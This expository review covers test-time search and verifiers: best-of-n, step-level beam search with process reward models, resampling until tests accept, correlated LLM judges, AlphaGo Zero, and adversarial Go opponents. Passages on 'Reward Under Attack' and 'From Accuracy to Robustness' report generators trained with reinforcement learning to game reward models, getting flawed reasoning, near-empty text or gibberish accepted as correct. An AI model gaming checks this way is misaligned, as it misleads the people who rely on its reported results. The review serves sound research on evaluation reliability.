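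The training method left the verifier poorly prepared for large pools of solutions. It was trained on 100 solutions per problem, so the highest-scoring of 3,200 could be of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data. Some of its training labels were also misleading, because a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that their verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly, since a small verifier was still very effective with a much larger generator.

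Letting several highly ranked solutions vote on the final answer gave better results than choosing only the top-ranked one. Voting worked best among the top three to five solutions with 100 samples, and among roughly the top 30 with 3,200 samples. A single wrong solution that the verifier overrates can't win such a vote unless other highly ranked solutions reach the same answer. Voting protects less against a common mistake that the verifier consistently overrates.

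### Step-level beam search

Best-of-n scores only complete solutions, so it uses as much computation on a solution that goes wrong in the first line as on a good one. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which lets a program abandon bad solutions early.

Step-level beam search works like the beam search used in translation, but it extends the text by a whole reasoning step at a time and ranks the results by the verifier's score. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, the program samples 16 first steps and keeps the four that score highest. It then samples four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again, and keeps the four that score highest. It repeats this until the solutions are complete.

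Step-by-step search can fail because it cannot return to a path it has discarded. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and at each step the verifier has a 95 percent chance of keeping at least one path that can still lead to the right answer. The chance that such a path survives all ten selections is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Best-of-n avoids this risk because it selects only once, at the end.

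A process reward model also has to suit the generator. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, first trained one on a public set of GPT-4 solutions in which people had marked each step right or wrong. Even best-of-n easily exploited its errors, probably because their generator, Google's PaLM 2, wrote different kinds of solutions. They then had PaLM 2 complete each partial solution several times and used the share of correct results as the training label, so the new verifier's score estimated how likely PaLM 2 was to succeed from a given step. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise warns that a process reward model often gives inaccurate scores to outputs from a generator it was not trained on.

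### Gains and losses by difficulty

Snell and colleagues compared step-level beam search with best-of-n on 500 MATH problems. Both methods ended with a weighted vote, which added up the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same final answer. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew toward 256 solutions, and it often fell behind best-of-n.

The overall average hid large differences between problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts, and compared budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256:

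| Difficulty for PaLM 2 | Effect of beam search |
|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 (easiest) | Accuracy fell as the budget grew, while best-of-n showed no such decline |
| Groups 3 and 4 | Consistently better than best-of-n |
| Group 5 (hardest) | Hardly any progress with either method |

On easy problems, most samples are already correct, so searching can improve little and mainly amplifies the verifier's errors. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare, and even an imperfect verifier can help the generator find one. On the hardest problems, there are almost no correct solutions for the search to find.

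Some solutions found by heavy search ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others had only one or two steps. These faults resemble the loops and truncated translations produced by maximising a model's own probability, although here the score came from a trained verifier.

A more elaborate method, lookahead search, has the generator continue each candidate for up to three more steps before the verifier scores it. This should make the scores more accurate, but with the same total compute, lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods. Snell and colleagues attribute this partly to stronger exploitation of the verifier's errors. But looking three steps ahead also quadruples the compute per candidate, so a budget of 256 generations allows only 64 candidates, which could explain much of the difference.

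Since the best method depends on the problem, Snell and colleagues also had a program choose the method based on the problem's difficulty. In some cases, this nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation (16 solutions instead of 64, for example). The program could estimate difficulty from the verifier's average score, without knowing the right answers. However, this estimate took 2,048 samples per problem, and the comparison excludes the computation used to generate and score them.

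### Valid paths that the verifier discards

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared step-level beam search with plain sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. As verifiers, they tested a process reward model, which judged whether each step was correct, and a value model, which estimated how likely a partial solution was to end in the right answer. They measured coverage among the finished solutions.

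With one solution per problem, search guided by the process reward model scored more than 20 percentage points higher than plain sampling on GSM8K. With 16 solutions, search scored lower than plain sampling, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The next table shows the change in coverage, in points, when DeepSeekMath used search instead of plain sampling. MATH has five difficulty levels. For each of the last two rows, the generator and verifiers were not trained on any problems of that row's level.

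| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
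| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficit at 32 solutions generally grows with difficulty. It is also larger for unfamiliar problems, though only slightly with the process reward model. Part of this pattern may come from the measure, because if search and 32 plain samples both solve nearly every easy problem, there is little room for a gap.

The coverage of search kept growing with the number of solutions, but more slowly than that of plain sampling, so most of these deficits arose mainly because the verifier limited the gains, not because quality declined. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues always kept eight paths and increased the number of candidates from which the verifier chose them. This did not help, and in some cases coverage fell.

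Coverage also favors plain sampling, because the 32 sampled solutions are independent, while the paths in a beam can share their first steps and therefore the same early mistake. A user who needs one answer still has to pick it from the 32. The search, however, had the advantage of more computation, because it generated eight candidates for every step it kept.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs in which the value model kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed every partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the generator produced valid partial solutions but the value model discarded all of them at some step. In the rest, the generator produced no valid partial solution at some step. These shares are approximate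 because all the sampled completions of a valid partial solution may fail, and a completion of an invalid one may reach the right answer by luck.

Verifier-guided search most often discarded every valid path when few of the candidates were valid, which is also when a good verifier matters most. On the unfamiliar level 5 problems, selecting candidates almost at random kept at least one valid path 11.2 percentage points more often than following the verifier's ranking.

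### The same search with two scorers

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of step-level beam search that differed only in the scorer. They ran both with three small language models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. In one version, each model scored its own reasoning by perplexity, so the search preferred text to which the model assigned high probability. The other version used a process reward model trained on mathematics solutions.

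With a beam width of k, the program sampled k continuations of each of the k paths and kept the best k of the resulting k² candidates. A width of 1 therefore means a single sample with no selection. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with standard errors:

| Model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.4 ± 1.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 3.4 | −5.4 |
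| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 2.7 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process reward model | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 75.1 ± 1.3 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 65.4 ± 2.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B, process reward model | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 51.2 ± 3.7 | +8.9 |

Whether widening the beam helped or hurt depended on the scorer, which is strong evidence that beam search itself did not cause the losses. The individual changes are less certain. If the errors at the two widths are independent, each gain with the process reward model is about twice its standard error, while the two losses with perplexity are 1.2 and 1.5 times theirs. The perplexity results for Llama and Mistral could therefore reflect no real change.

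Dalal and colleagues traced one wrong selection in a biology question. Among 12 candidates, a path to the wrong answer scored −3.041, and one to the right answer scored −3.050. With perplexity as the scorer, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44 percent of 2,770 biology selections. A small margin doesn't prove that a selection is wrong, because two good paths can also score similarly, but a scorer that seldom separates the candidates gives a search little guidance.

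The experiment covers only beam widths of 1 to 4, because a single run on one subject at width 4 took about a week on one graphics processor. Dalal and colleagues derive a formula for the widest useful beam from the scorer's noise, but these runs can't show where the process reward model's gains would end. Their results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who also saw gains at small budgets with a process reward model trained on the same public data. The runs also don't show that search was the best use of the computation, because the experiment did not compare the width-4 search, which generated 16 candidates per step, with a vote among 16 ordinary solutions.

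### How reliable recent verifiers are

Verifiers have improved since these experiments, but they also have to judge harder work. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematical experts mark 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. They then tested 29 verifiers on the same steps. They scored each verifier by the harmonic mean of the share of correct work it accepted and the share of faulty work it rejected. Random guessing scores 50, and a verifier that accepts everything scores 0.

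GPT-5 did best, scoring 85.8 for judging individual steps and 69.7 for finding the first error in a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest open process reward model at finding the first error, scored 37.3 on that task, compared with 78.3 on an older, easier test. The weakest verifiers failed by marking nearly every step as correct.

In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9 percent of valid proofs and rejected 73.3 percent of invalid ones. In a search that uses a verifier with these rates, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on how many candidates are valid. If only one in ten is valid, about three quarters of the accepted proofs are wrong.

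A better generator can make a verifier less reliable. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers caught far fewer errors when the generator was stronger, and that selection helped weak to medium generators most. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that rejected 68 percent of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong one's. Gao and colleagues found that generator size had little effect, but they tested general instructions rather than mathematics.

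High accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't guarantee that a verifier will remain accurate under optimisation. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the usual tests measure how well a process reward model finds errors or ranks solutions, but not what happens when a program builds solutions to maximise the model's score.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this with reinforcement learning. They trained a small language model on competition problems, using only the scores of openly available process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4 percent. The researchers attribute 43 percent of the increase in score to changes in style. One reward model encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and another encouraged short texts that avoided errors because they had almost no content.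 This is a harsher test than searching over samples, because training changes the generator. The generator had only 1.5 billion parameters, so its accuracy may have been low partly because the problems were too hard for it.

Even verifiers given the right answer have this weakness. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a language model to judge whether a solution's final answer matched a reference answer. The training improved its accuracy on a fixed test, but after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model generating solutions learned to get a single symbol or a long string of gibberish accepted as correct. Larger verifiers were usually harder to fool, but some remained vulnerable. The most robust verifier gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and its scores stayed close to those of a trusted judge throughout training.

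Some changes make verifiers more reliable. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, letting the open model gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its score for judging steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments by a smaller version hardly helped. *QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system, reports more false acceptances when the same model wrote and checked proofs, even in separate sessions, so the system's developers made the checking more independent.

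Stricter checking can catch more errors, but it also rejects more correct proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that examined proofs step by step. In a very small test, it caught the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones, while ordinary language-model checkers missed the flaws. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that even small models could detect most errors when given a variety of strict instructions, but some of these instructions made them reject up to 37.3 percent of correct proofs.

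In best-of-n, wrongly rejecting a proof does little harm if the pool contains other valid ones, but a wrongly accepted proof can become the final output. A strict verifier is riskier in step-level beam search, where rejecting the only valid path early can make the whole search fail.

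## Code and answers resampled until a checker accepts

Software tests pass or fail each candidate program instead of scoring it. This allows a simpler procedure than best-of-n, called accept-or-reject selection or resampling. The system draws one program, runs the tests, and returns the program if it passes. Otherwise it draws another, until one passes or the budget runs out.

Resampling code until it passes a checker can greatly increase the share of problems solved. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported in software projects. With one attempt per problem, 15.9 percent of its fixes passed the project's tests. With 250 attempts, at least one fix passed for 56 percent of the problems, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43 percent. But the same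 tests both selected and graded the fixes, so any wrong fix that passed them was counted as a success.

### A ceiling set by wrong acceptances

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often this procedure returns a right answer. Let a be the chance that a sample is correct and the checker accepts it, and let s be the chance that the checker accepts a sample at all, right or wrong. The system returns a right answer on attempt k if the checker rejects the first k − 1 samples and then accepts a right one, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × a. Adding this up over N attempts gives

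success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and drawing more samples doesn't change it. The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts something within N attempts, which approaches one as N grows. The chance of success therefore can't exceed a/s, however many samples are drawn.

Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. On a task the model solves 30 percent of the time, a is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and s is 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so the ceiling is 79 percent. On a task it solves 1 percent of the time, a is 0.009 and s is 0.108, so the ceiling is 8 percent. The table shows how often the system returns a right or a wrong answer; in the remaining cases it returns nothing.

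| Attempts allowed | Easier task: right | Easier task: wrong | Harder task: right | Harder task: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 57% | 15% | 2.4% | 27% |
| 5 | 69% | 18% | 3.6% | 40% |
| 20 | 79% | 21% | 7.5% | 82% |
| No limit | 79% | 21% | 8.3% | 92% |

A thousand samples for the harder task would almost certainly include a right answer, but the system usually stops long before reaching one because the checker accepts a wrong answer. To raise the accuracy ceiling on that task to 90 percent, the checker could accept only about one in 1,000 wrong answers.

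The success rate levels off but never falls, because the system draws another sample only when it has nothing to return. Unlike in best-of-n, a later wrong answer can't replace a right one that the checker has accepted. The formula assumes that the samples for a task are independent and that the checker's error rates on that task stay the same.

Checkers also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues examined 122 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Some tests accepted only one particular output although the problem allowed several. Drawing more samples makes up for such rejections if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with a proof checker. Otherwise, each time a right answer is rejected, the next sample may be a wrong answer that the checker accepts.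 If the checker in the example accepted only 45 percent of right answers, the easier task's ceiling would drop from 79 to 66 percent.

With a single attempt, a checker can't raise the success rate. Iyengar analysed a software agent whose first attempts solved 32.5 percent of problems. The success rate fell to 25.1 percent when the agent returned its first attempt only if a language-model checker gave it at least a 50 percent chance of being right.

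### Weak and strong models with the same tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these ceilings on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each collection's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide whether a program was correct. For most models they drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, then calculated the accuracy each model would reach with unlimited samples.

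The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its programs that passed the tests but were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because its first attempt was right more often than their programs that had passed the tests.

One wrong program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also removed their decimal parts. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another sorted number words but dropped repeated ones. Some failures were less clear because the task didn't specify, for example, what should happen with an empty list. Most of the difference between models came from tasks with poor tests.

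Like trained verifiers, software tests catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share can still be higher for a weak model because it writes more wrong programs. At Iyengar's rates, if the weak model solves 10 percent of tasks, the strong one solves 90 percent, and the tests accept every right program, about 12 percent of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3 percent of the strong model's.

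Reward models also accepted more wrong answers from a stronger generator when the passing score was the same for every generator. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set each generator's passing score so that 90 percent of its right answers passed. Ordinary software tests have no such score to adjust.

Wrong programs still pass the tests in newer benchmarks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a more carefully checked benchmark related to SWE-bench Lite. The new tests rejected about one in five previously accepted fixes from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a lower estimate from an earlier study of three systems, in which an average of 7.8 percent of passing fixes were wrong.

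### When a wrong answer is worse than none

A wrong program that passes its tests may do more harm than no program. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and no answer 0. On the easier task in the example, each attempt adds 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20 on average, so trying again always raises the expected score. On the harder task, each attempt adds 0.009 − 0.099 = −0.09, so it is better not to try at all.

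A system that can't tell the two kinds of task apart has to use the same limit on attempts for both. If half of the tasks are of each kind, the average value per task is 0.06 with one attempt, peaks at 0.09 with three, and falls to −0.08 with 20, even though the success rate rises throughout. The value falls because the easier tasks tend to be finished first. After five attempts, the system has no answer yet for 13 percent of the easier tasks and 56 percent of the harder ones, so about four fifths of the remaining tasks are harder ones.

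Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval with Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. They set the penalty for a wrong program at zero to eight times the value of a right one and ignored the cost of computing. When the penalty was four times that value, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, and a high enough penalty made it best not to try at all.

Llama 3.1 8B had an average success rate of 87 percent on the easier 58 percent of tasks and 13 percent on the other 42 percent. The tests accepted about a quarter of its wrong programs. With these figures, the best limit is two attempts if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

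The best limit on attempts varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose much more slowly with further attempts, so the best limit was much higher, especially when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they did not estimate how much harm mistakes do in real use.

Knowing which tasks are hopeless would help, but only with an accurate checker. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many tasks. If the checker is perfect and a task with solve rate p has already been assigned k attempts, one more adds p(1 − p)ᵏ to the chance of solving it. An extra attempt therefore adds little for tasks that are nearly certain to be solved or nearly hopeless. Using a related model's past results to allocate attempts raised the share of tasks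 solved in the hardest set from 14 to 27 percent. The gain almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5 percent of wrong answers.

### Majority votes when there are no tests

Many questions have no tests to run, so systems often return the most common answer among the samples. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from voting or a reward model was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. In Iyengar's analysis of the same samples, majority voting stayed near 43 percent while coverage reached 98 percent.

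Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why the vote's accuracy stops improving as samples are added. With enough samples, the vote returns the model's most common answer to a problem. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time. If it gives one particular wrong answer 35 percent of the time, a large vote is almost never right, which is worse than taking a single sample. If no wrong answer exceeds 10 percent, a large vote is almost always right. Extra samples therefore help on some problems and hurt on others, and average accuracy levels off at the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct.

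On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right in about 27 percent of single samples. The vote levelled off at 45 percent by about 64 samples, while coverage reached 88 percent at 256. The model gave the right answer more than half of the time on only 20 percent of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with its errors scattered over many different answers. Despite the paper's title, the average did not fall noticeably in this experiment, and the harm was limited to individual problems.

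A separate checker can recover some correct answers that voting misses, particularly when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Zeng, He and colleagues tested this in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) on 100 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts that take long web searches to find. GLM-4.5 used about 75 searches to find an answer and 18 to check one. With 32 attempts per question, at least one attempt was correct on 67 percent of questions, but voting chose the correct answer on 40.8 percent.

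With eight attempts, voting scored 35.7 percent. The score rose to 45 percent when the same model checked each answer on the web and its confidence determined the weight of each vote. This took about 100 extra searches per question. Increasing attempts from eight to 32 took about 560 extra searches and raised the score by only half as much.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Another way to improve a checker is to have several language models judge each answer, and to accept the answer if most of them approve. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes, but they often make the same ones.

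Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics converts them into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

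On the main test, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

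Judges' shared mistakes matter even more when a system resamples answers until the judges approve one. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote makes such answers more likely to pass.

Whether this lowers the ceiling depends on how the vote affects right answers. Suppose 60 percent of wrong answers are each accepted by 75 percent of judges, and the other 40 percent are each accepted by 5 percent. One randomly chosen judge then accepts 47 percent of wrong answers, while a large panel accepts 60 percent. If every judge accepts the same 90 percent of right answers, the panel accepts 90 percent too. If the generator solves the task 40 percent of the time, the ceiling drops from 56 percent with one judge to 50 percent with the panel.

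But if 60 percent of judges accept each right answer, the panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46 to 53 percent. In general, more judging lowers the ceiling when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the vote raised the acceptance rate from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong answers and from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for right answers. The rate rose by a larger factor for wrong answers, and the ceiling fell on 61 percent of problems. But the average ceiling barely changed, and the success rate changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra calls mostly wasted computation.

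On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the checker accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7 percent more right ones with the nine calls. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

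## Game play and machine-checked proofs, where search often helps

Search over a learned scorer has had its clearest success in board games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The program can play the most probable move right away, or first use the network to search through possible continuations. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated both versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

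| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Five seconds of search per move added 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

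### How AlphaGo Zero searches and learns

The program builds a tree of possible continuations by running simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the moves that look best until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program scores each move by adding a bonus to the average value of the positions it has already examined after that move. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. After nine visits, the fraction is a tenth of its original size, so the search gradually turns to other moves unless the move's average value is high. After the simulations, the program favors the move it has visited most.

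Averaging makes this method less sensitive to single errors than best-of-n. If the network gives one position a 90 percent chance of winning and 99 related positions 50 percent, the average is 50.4 percent, whereas best-of-n would pick the outlier. The search also runs more simulations from an overrated position, and the opponent's replies in those simulations often expose the mistake.

The rules of Go help in two ways. The program knows exactly which position follows each move, so the search never relies on an imagined continuation, and it can determine the winner of a finished game without a learned judge. During training, it adjusted the network to reduce this loss, plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large:

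loss = (z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the network's probabilities for the moves. π₁, π₂ and so on are the search's probabilities for the same moves, based on how often it visited each one. The first term trains the network to predict who will win, and the second trains it to choose moves as the search does.

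The network therefore learns from the positions the search leads to. If the search steers toward a position with v = 0.8 and the program loses, the first term is 3.24, and training lowers the estimate for such positions. The next round of games uses the corrected network. A reward model used for best-of-n usually gets no such correction, because its developers train it once, mostly on ordinary samples.

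Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. DeepMind later used the same approach in AlphaZero, which also mastered chess and shogi.

### Game trees in which deeper search does harm

Exact rules alone don't guarantee that search will help. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed mathematically that in some games, looking further ahead with minimax search makes decisions worse, a behavior Nau called pathological. In minimax search, a program evaluates the positions at the end of its lookahead and works backward, assuming each player always chooses the best move.

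A simplified game illustrates the effect. Every position offers two moves, the positions they lead to have unrelated results, and the player to move can win from 62 percent of positions. An evaluator misjudges 10 percent of positions, no matter how many moves ahead they are. A position is lost if both moves lead to a win for the opponent. A program looking one move ahead recognises the loss only if it judges both resulting positions correctly, so it misjudges lost positions 19 percent of the time. It does better on won positions, but its overall error rate still rises from 10 to 11.7 percent. The rate rises to 14.1 percent when the program looks two moves ahead and 19.3 percent when it looks four moves ahead.

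Real games usually differ from this one in ways that help search. Neighboring positions in chess or Go tend to have similar prospects, and positions near the end of a game are often easier to judge. So Nau's result doesn't imply that ordinary chess programs will get worse with deeper search, and in practice they generally get better.

### Tree search in Atari games

A learned scorer can also fail because search reaches positions unlike those in its training data. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added tree search to Rainbow agents that already played Atari video games at a superhuman level. Before each action, their program tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth in an exact simulator. It added the points won in each sequence to the agent's estimate of the points still to come, then took the first action of the sequence with the highest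 total.

In many cases, the agents scored lower with search than without it, and sometimes they did no better than random play. The drop was especially large when they looked only one step ahead. The simulator was exact, so the problem was in the agents' value estimates.

In one example from Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, the ball was falling and the best action was to move left, which the agent's direct estimates favored. But when the agent looked one step ahead, it gave the lowest values to the positions after moving left, so it moved right. During training, it had mostly moved left in such situations, so it had learned realistic, low values for the positions that followed. It had rarely seen the positions that followed other actions, and it overrated them.

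The agent and its own one-step search also seldom agreed in Breakout, where they chose the same action in only 18 percent of positions, or in Frostbite, where they did so in about 2 percent. Search hurt performance most in Frostbite, which allows 18 actions and so gives the search more chances to find an overrated one.

Hallak and colleagues corrected the search by subtracting a penalty from every sequence that starts with an action other than the agent's usual choice:

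penalty = γᵈ × [√(log A) × (δₑ√d − δₒ√(d − 1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8]

A is the number of possible actions, d is the search depth, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The program measures how much its value estimate for each action changes when it looks one step ahead. This change is δₒ for the usual action and averages δₑ for the others. If δₒ is 1, δₑ is 1.5 and the depth is 2, the part in brackets is 1.14 with four actions and 1.73 with 18. The penalty is larger when the alternatives are less familiar or when there are more of them.

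With this correction, scores rose steadily as the search went deeper. At a depth of four, they had more than doubled in several games, and in BeamRider they were about five times as high as without search. Hallak and colleagues also tuned the size of the penalty, which may account for part of the gain. In Asteroids, search worked equally well without the correction.

Training with search made the correction unnecessary. After two days of training, new agents that searched four steps ahead scored higher than agents that searched one step ahead in all five games tested. In Asteroids, for example, the score was 17,929 with four steps and 2,093 with one. Not every extra step helped, but the results support the view that a scorer works better when it has learned from the positions that the search reaches. Some of the same researchers later applied their analysis to language models in Dalal and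 colleagues' comparison of perplexity and process reward models.

### Opponents trained to find blind spots in Go programs

Self-play corrects a network only on the kinds of positions that arise when the program plays itself, and an opponent that plays differently can lead it into other kinds. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's own training. The opponent could predict KataGo's moves by querying its network, and it learned to steer the game toward a type of position that KataGo badly misjudged.

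| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the trained opponent |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 72% |

The opponent lost to human amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by being good at Go. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 simulations it plays much better than any human. Searching harder therefore made KataGo far stronger in ordinary games but only partly protected it against this opponent. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the difference between them may be due to chance, but both percentages are clearly below the 97.3 percent at 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

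In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before KataGo lost a large group of stones. More search made its evaluations of these positions more accurate. But the search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine, so it can easily neglect the moves that would reveal the problem.

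KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training, and the original opponent stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents against the improved program. One of them won 56 percent of its games even though KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Search protected much better against another opponent, trained against a version of KataGo that the researchers had hardened themselves. That opponent won 81 percent of games when the program used 512 simulations per move, but never more than about 4 percent when it used 4,096.

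### Attempts that a proof checker can judge

A proof checker can score mathematical proofs more reliably than any learned network can. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, whereas software tests try a program on only some of its possible inputs.

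A correct kernel accepts no invalid proofs, so extra attempts can't add false acceptances. In the resampling formula, the ceiling a/s is then 100 percent. Suppose each independent attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof. Ten thousand attempts will almost certainly include a valid proof, and the kernel will identify it. With the imperfect checker from the resampling example, more than 99 percent of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

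Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the formal statement is correct, all that matters is that a proof exists. A long, ugly proof is as good as an elegant one, as long as the computer has enough memory to check it.

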